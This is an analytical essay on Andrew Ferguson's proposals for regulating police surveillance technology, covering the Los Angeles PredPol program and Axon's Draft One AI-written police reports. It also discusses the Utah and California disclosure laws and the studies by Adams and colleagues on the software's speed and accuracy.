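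Ruha Benjamin and Amna Akbar connect this to a wider critique. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Benjamin argues that designers build existing racial inequality into software that looks neutral, a pattern she calls the New Jim Code. Akbar, a law professor, argues in *Toward a Radical Imagination of Law* (2018) that conventional police reforms treat symptoms and may do harm, because they bring money and legitimacy to the institutions that maintain inequality. The movement she describes wants to shift power to Black and other marginalized communities and reduce the role of police and prisons in public life.

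Ferguson replies that abolishing the police is not politically feasible soon, because the alternatives do not yet exist at the necessary scale. Anyone who accepts some role for police in the meantime, even if only to investigate violent crime, must regulate them by deciding which tools they may use, against whom and under what rules. He thinks Benjamin's own proposals also lead to regulation, since she wants audits for racial equity and an independent community body to oversee technology. He adds that taking data away from police would return them to the older methods that led to calls for abolition.

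The reply works against people who want to keep the police but oppose all police technology on principle. It is weaker against the coalition's actual complaint. A flat ban on facial recognition also sets a legal limit, but it needs no impact reports or hearings and doesn't let police claim public approval. Someone can therefore accept that detectives will exist for decades and still prefer simple bans to supervised use. The evidence on whether oversight entrenches surveillance is mixed. Oakland's commission helped to ban a technology, whereas Seattle's reviewers spent much of their time documenting tools the city already had. The coalition pressed for the official audit that helped to end LASER, so it has found some use for oversight in practice.

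Ferguson calls abolition intellectually consistent and counts local bans on facial recognition among the clearest legislative victories over any surveillance technology. He admits that nearly every abolitionist criticism of the technocratic approach also applies to his own test, which he describes as "stronger medicine—but not a cure." In American University's *Techs and Balances*, he presented distrust of power as common ground for civil libertarians and supporters of the police. Abolitionists share that distrust but extend it to the councils, auditors and courts he relies on.

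### What happened with PredPol

The campaign against PredPol, a predictive policing program in Los Angeles, offers some evidence for both sides. The police department began testing the program in 2011 to forecast burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The software used the type, time and place of past crimes, taken from calls for service, to mark 500-by-500-foot areas on a map. Officers patrolled these areas when they had no calls to answer.

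Activists called the Los Angeles program racist. Ferguson agrees that if policing discriminates, software that directs police will reproduce the discrimination. But some critics also claimed that PredPol learned from biased drug arrests, which was false in Los Angeles, where it used neither arrests nor drug crimes. The claim drew on *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac considered what would happen if police applied PredPol's algorithm to drug arrest records in Oakland. They concluded that it would direct police disproportionately at minority communities. Their warning about using the algorithm with biased records was sound, but the study did not describe the Los Angeles program.

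Calls about burglaries and stolen cars depend less on police discretion than drug arrests do, and Ferguson points out that victims often report these crimes for insurance. But the calls are not neutral either, because people without insurance or with reason to fear the police may not make them. PredPol's founders reported that its results essentially mirrored the existing racial disparities of policing in the city. Ferguson's statute doesn't set a standard for judging such a result. A tool that leaves disparities unchanged would pass if the only test were whether it makes them worse. PredPol would have failed the standard Ferguson gives elsewhere in the article, where he writes that failing to improve racially disparate policing is "reason enough not to use it."

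The coalition's argument about Skid Row, a poor district with a large homeless population, was better than the one about drug arrests. The coalition expected PredPol's forecasts to be concentrated inside the district, but when it mapped them, they clustered around the edges. It concluded that the software was drawing a digital border to contain the people who lived there. The map alone does not prove that purpose, since the software may have followed reports of property crime in the surrounding blocks. But a panel of Skid Row residents might have asked about the pattern, which an audit of the input data would have missed.

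The inspector general's 2019 review of LASER also covered PredPol. Records of how long officers spent in the marked areas were unreliable, partly because officers under- and over-reported their visits, so the inspector general could not draw firm conclusions about whether the program reduced crime. This does not prove that the software was useless, but after eight years the department should have been able to show some benefit.

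The department ended its PredPol contract in April 2020, citing budget cuts. Ferguson attributes the decision to public pressure and the lack of evidence. He also argues that ending the contract changed little, because patrols continued and the department's strategic plan called for more analysis of crime hot spots and more data-driven patrols. That plan covered 2019 to 2021 and so began before the contract ended, which makes it better evidence that the department continued its existing approach than that it replaced PredPol with something new. The police budget later rose, and PredPol renamed itself Geolitica.

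The department was free to sign with another vendor. Writing about Atlanta's plate readers, Hassen (2026) similarly argues in *Flock camera resistance is just the beginning. Let’s avoid a ‘1984′ scenario* that the city needs to regulate the industry and not just switch brands. Ferguson's statute would have required the Los Angeles police to seek approval from the council and a panel of residents before using the next product. If both had approved, the department could have claimed that the neighborhood wanted the product, which is what the coalition fears.

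## Vendors, AI-written police reports and the case for police technology

Prosecutors and judges learn most of what they know about an ordinary arrest from the officer's report, and language models now write the first draft of many reports. Ferguson calls legal suspicion that rests on a report drafted this way "generative suspicion". His article *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) focuses on Draft One, which Axon, the dominant American seller of Tasers and body cameras, launched in April 2024. Axon says that about 600 departments use Draft One and that it has produced some 600,000 reports, according to rawveg's *AI Writes the Police Report*.

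### How Draft One writes a report

When an officer stops recording, the body camera uploads its audio and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, a language model can turn the transcript into a narrative. According to Axon's user guide, the officer picks the recordings, enters the incident type and charge level, chooses a length of roughly 200 to 800 words, and can type or dictate extra details. Where the audio lacks a fact, the draft contains a bracketed "INSERT" prompt, which the officer must replace or delete. Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that the report matches their recollection.

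Errors can enter at every step. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Axon staff, notes that traffic noise, radio chatter and overlapping voices can lead the software to attribute one person's words to another. The model can also misread an accurate transcript. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asks whether a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening might appear to confess. Sometimes the software describes things that never happened. In Utah, according to Techdirt, it picked up the soundtrack of a film and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Criminal Legal News recounts an example from prosecutors in King County, Washington, in which Draft One placed an officer at a scene where he had not been. The King County error is more dangerous than the Utah one because a tired reader could easily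 miss it.

Ferguson also worries about drafts that contain no obvious falsehood. As Mary Fan explains in her Jotwell review of the article, the order of events can decide whether a police action was constitutional, and the software's wording can blur that order. Suppose an officer frisks a man and only then notices a bulge in his jacket. A draft with the wording "observed a bulge and conducted a frisk" would resemble reports of lawful frisks and supply a justification the officer did not have at the time.

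The officer's signature is the main protection against these problems, but reading a draft can change what the officer remembers. For *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. They report in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), that errors in such a report distorted people's memory and that two safeguards, one of them active review, only partly prevented this.

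### Why the draft matters and what Ferguson recommends

Ferguson writes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that more than 95% of criminal cases end in plea bargains. In minor cases, the police report can determine the charge, whether the defendant waits in jail, the plea offer, the sentence and even the outcome of a later probation hearing. Perhaps no one will ever compare the report with the recording.

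He also argues that paperwork restrains police. An officer who must spend an hour writing up a trivial arrest has a reason to let the person go, and software that writes the report weakens that reason.

The article calls for more transparency about how the software encodes preferred and prohibited language. In his later essay, Ferguson says that, at a minimum, more states should pass laws like Utah's and California's, and departments should follow the technology companies' own recommendations. He adds that these steps may not be enough without scrutiny from courts, legal experts and defense lawyers.

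This program is mild for Ferguson, who proposed the tyrant test. Expecting departments to follow the vendor's recommendations is close to the trust lens, and the essay gives reasons to doubt that they will. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, deliberately turned off settings that disclosed the use of AI. Some chiefs could not tell which reports the software had drafted, because officers had pasted its text into reports they presented as their own. The ACLU (2024), which quotes Ferguson's article on the importance of police reports, concludes that departments should not use the technology.

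### The Utah and California laws

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's much more demanding law, now *Penal Code section 13663*, in October 2025.

| | Utah Legislature | California Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | A fixed statement, plus the name of every AI program used |
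| Officer's sign-off | The author certifies having read and reviewed the report for accuracy | The officer verifies having reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct |
| Drafts | No rule | The agency keeps the first AI draft as long as the final report |
| Audit trail | No rule | The agency records who used the AI and which footage it used |
| Vendors | No rule | They may use police data only for the agency's purposes, under a court order, or to fix and improve the system |

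A defense lawyer in Utah can learn that software wrote part of a report but not which part. A lawyer in California could compare the first draft with the final version, but only if the police or a judge hands over the draft. California's law requires agencies to keep the draft but doesn't specify who may see it. It also contains no penalty and no right to sue, both of which Ferguson considers essential in surveillance law.

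California's audit trail has another gap. Officers can add typed or spoken notes before the model writes the draft, but according to Axon's guide, the system logs only that they added notes and does not store the notes themselves. If the first draft mentions a knife that nobody on the recording mentions, the officer may have put it in a note or the model may have invented it. A reviewer could not tell which from the draft and the footage, so the law should require agencies to keep the notes too.

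When EFF investigated Draft One in July 2025, the product did not keep even the first draft, which was deleted when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager told police that this was "by design," because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but little else. Lafayette's police said they could not produce a list of their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in the text of such reports, so it could use a keyword search, which found more than 3,000 from about four months. Axon was tracking internally which reports used the product.

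After California passed its law requiring police to keep AI-generated drafts, EFF pointed out that either Axon had to change Draft One or police had to save the drafts themselves or stop using the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now has a section on an "Original AI-generated draft retention report." The timing suggests that California's law changed a product sold across the country, although departments in other states have no duty to keep the drafts.

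Utah's attempt to go further failed. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made each agency publish which safeguards its software offered and which of them officers could switch off. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but the House killed it in March by striking its enacting clause, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Even under this bill, failing to comply would not have stopped an agency from using the technology or the resulting evidence.

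The safeguards are optional. A department can have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. It can also require a minimum amount of editing. But deleting the absurd sentences shows only that the officer noticed them. Axon's guide says that officers can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces, before the software asks them to sign anything.

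### What the companies owe

Ferguson's statute would affect vendors mainly through their police customers, because a company would have to supply the evidence police need for approval in order to make a sale. Except for destroying or encrypting data, the duties he proposes fall on police, and he does not propose a right to sue vendors. The Illinois biometric law he cites as a precedent applies to private companies, so a legislature could copy it to make vendors liable.

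Vendors' own interests may justify legal limits on AI-written police reports. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the companies selling report-writing software also sell other equipment that appears in the reports. He cites a training slideshow in which Vigilant, a plate-reader company, recommended that police leave plate readers out of their reports where possible. Motorola, which has since bought Vigilant, sells an AI report writer. So does Axon, which also sells Tasers, drones and plate readers. A company could instruct its model to mention such products rarely or flatteringly, and outsiders don't know what instructions the models get.

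Stanley doubts that any company is doing this yet. California's law would not reveal it, because a biased first draft looks like any other first draft. An independent tester could check for it by giving the software two transcripts that are identical except that the officer uses a Taser in one and a baton in the other, then comparing the tone of the resulting reports. Ferguson's call for transparency about preferred and prohibited language is a step toward such testing, but it would need to be backed by a legal right to test the product.

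Public pressure can get a vendor to change its product without a law. Flock, the plate-reader company, also sells microphones that detect gunshots, and it had promoted "distress detection," which would alert police to sounds such as screaming. It withdrew the feature in 2026, sooner than most legislation could have forced it to. But Flock could bring the feature back, since the withdrawal was voluntary and the microphones are still installed, and its competitors haven't promised to forgo it. Pressure works best on features that people hear about and can easily picture. The missing drafts in Axon's software were harder to picture, and EFF had to search public records and manuals to document the problem.

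Prosecutors can also act without a statute. EFF reported that the King County prosecutor's office told police it would not accept reports written with AI for now. This gives officers a stronger reason to comply than a disclosure rule does, because a case can't proceed if prosecutors refuse it. But that incentive lasts only as long as the office keeps its policy.

### The case for the technology

Supporters can argue that plate readers and phone records help solve crimes and clear suspects, as Ferguson grants. Delay can also hurt people, since a burglar may keep breaking into homes while a city holds hearings on a camera network. Detectives also know things that a panel of residents does not, such as which records usually help solve a case. This argument assumes only that most police are trying to solve crimes and that the technology's benefits will come sooner than a tyrant who would abuse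 it.

The most practical argument for Draft One is that it could help departments that are short of officers. Axon's Noah Spitzer-Williams told Police Magazine about a commander who had money for ten more officers, could not fill the posts, and recommended buying the software instead. Short-handed departments in Michigan are weighing the same choice, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). In Axon's marketing (2024), a Fort Collins sergeant said the software cut report-writing time by 67%.

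Some officers also think the reports are better. An Oklahoma City sergeant told Fortune (2024) that a draft produced in eight seconds was "100% accurate" and better than anything he could have written. It included another officer's mention of the color of the suspects' car, which the sergeant didn't remember hearing. That detail might help catch someone, but the sergeant would be signing, and perhaps testifying to, something he knew only from the draft.

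In a more systematic study, Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports without knowing which had been written with the system. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI-assisted reports higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but they did not rate accuracy.

Human-written reports aren't always reliable either. Fan notes in Jotwell that officers were pasting boilerplate into reports long before AI, and Ferguson acknowledges that much report writing is already filling in blanks. A draft generated from a recording might restrain a dishonest officer, since anyone who kept the original draft could see what he changed. AI can also be used to monitor police. *Criminology* published two randomized trials, at two large agencies, of software that reviews body camera footage,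 and *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the results "mixed but positive."

### What Adams's experiments found

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, has tested the two main selling points of Draft One, speed and quality. In *No man's hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers and found no time savings. Matthew Barter, a co-author who works for the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, told Proof News in *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that officers probably spent the time checking and correcting drafts, and still had to enter data by hand. EFF reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no time savings in their own trial.

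Vendors' figures for time saved differ from one another and from the trial's result. Adams said in Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that Axon had advertised savings of 82%, a number he found "implausibly precise." The paper by Axon's engineers puts the savings at 42%, or about 22 minutes a report, based on users' own estimates. Such estimates are unreliable. When Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed officers after the trial for *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025), 48% of those who had used the tool said it saved them time.

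Barter thinks the work feels faster because it involves "a lot less thinking." None of these trials measured arrests, but even if the software saves no time, it could weaken the deterrent to arrests that Ferguson sees in paperwork. An officer deciding at the end of a shift whether to arrest someone responds to how tedious the report will feel.

In the study of quality, Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports to 92 supervisors who had approved reports for about 22 years on average. Officers had used Draft One to help write 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU. The supervisors did not know which reports those were and could identify them no better than chance. They rated the two groups about equally overall but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They would have approved about 22% of the reports in each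 group.

The accuracy result is weaker than it looks. The supervisors scored six qualities, and the difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.038. If the six scores were independent and AI made no difference, at least one result that strong would appear about a fifth of the time. All six estimates favored the human reports, which the researchers treat as further evidence, but the same people scored the same reports on all six qualities, so the scores are probably correlated. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained when checked against the video. Language models have improved a great deal since the 2024 trial.

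In Adams's study, supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less complete, which makes sense because the software works from audio alone, yet they approved them as often as other reports. Police1, a police trade site, advises that supervisors should take as much responsibility for an AI-assisted report as the officer who signs it. Adams's results suggest that this would catch few problems without different training. A better model would not fix the gaps, because it still could not describe a gesture that nobody mentioned.

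The evidence does not support Axon's claim that Draft One saves time, and it shows that the software's reports read somewhat more smoothly but may be less accurate. This evidence has little bearing on plate readers or phone records, which have a much stronger case for helping to solve crimes. Ferguson is willing to accept litigation, delay and stalled innovation, but their effects would depend on the tool. Delaying Draft One for a year would do a police department little harm if the software saves no time, while the same delay to a plate-reader network could leave some robberies unsolved.

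### A more permissive rule

The Policing Project at New York University, which reviewed ShotSpotter, allows for this difference. Like Ferguson, it wants democratic approval and written rules, but it weighs a tool's benefits against its harms, while Ferguson starts by assuming abuse. A city that followed the project's approach could approve a useful tool with conditions even if the safeguards would not stop a tyrant.

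Such a city might start using Draft One with the setting that Police Magazine described as Axon's default, which excluded felonies and arrests. Officers would use the software for reports on stolen bicycles and minor collisions while the department timed them and checked a sample of reports against the video. If the software didn't save time or the reports weren't accurate, the city would end the contract. This trial would be compatible with Ferguson's recommendations on AI reports, but his tyrant test would require a statute first.

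The trial can weigh benefits against harms only if someone measures both, and the department that wants to keep the software usually holds the data. Ferguson would recognize this weakness from Los Angeles, where the police used PredPol for years without keeping records good enough to judge it. An outside evaluator would help, as would a contract that lapses on a set date unless the council renews it. The council would also need to decide before the trial begins how much time the software must save, and how many errors it may make, for the trial to count as a success.
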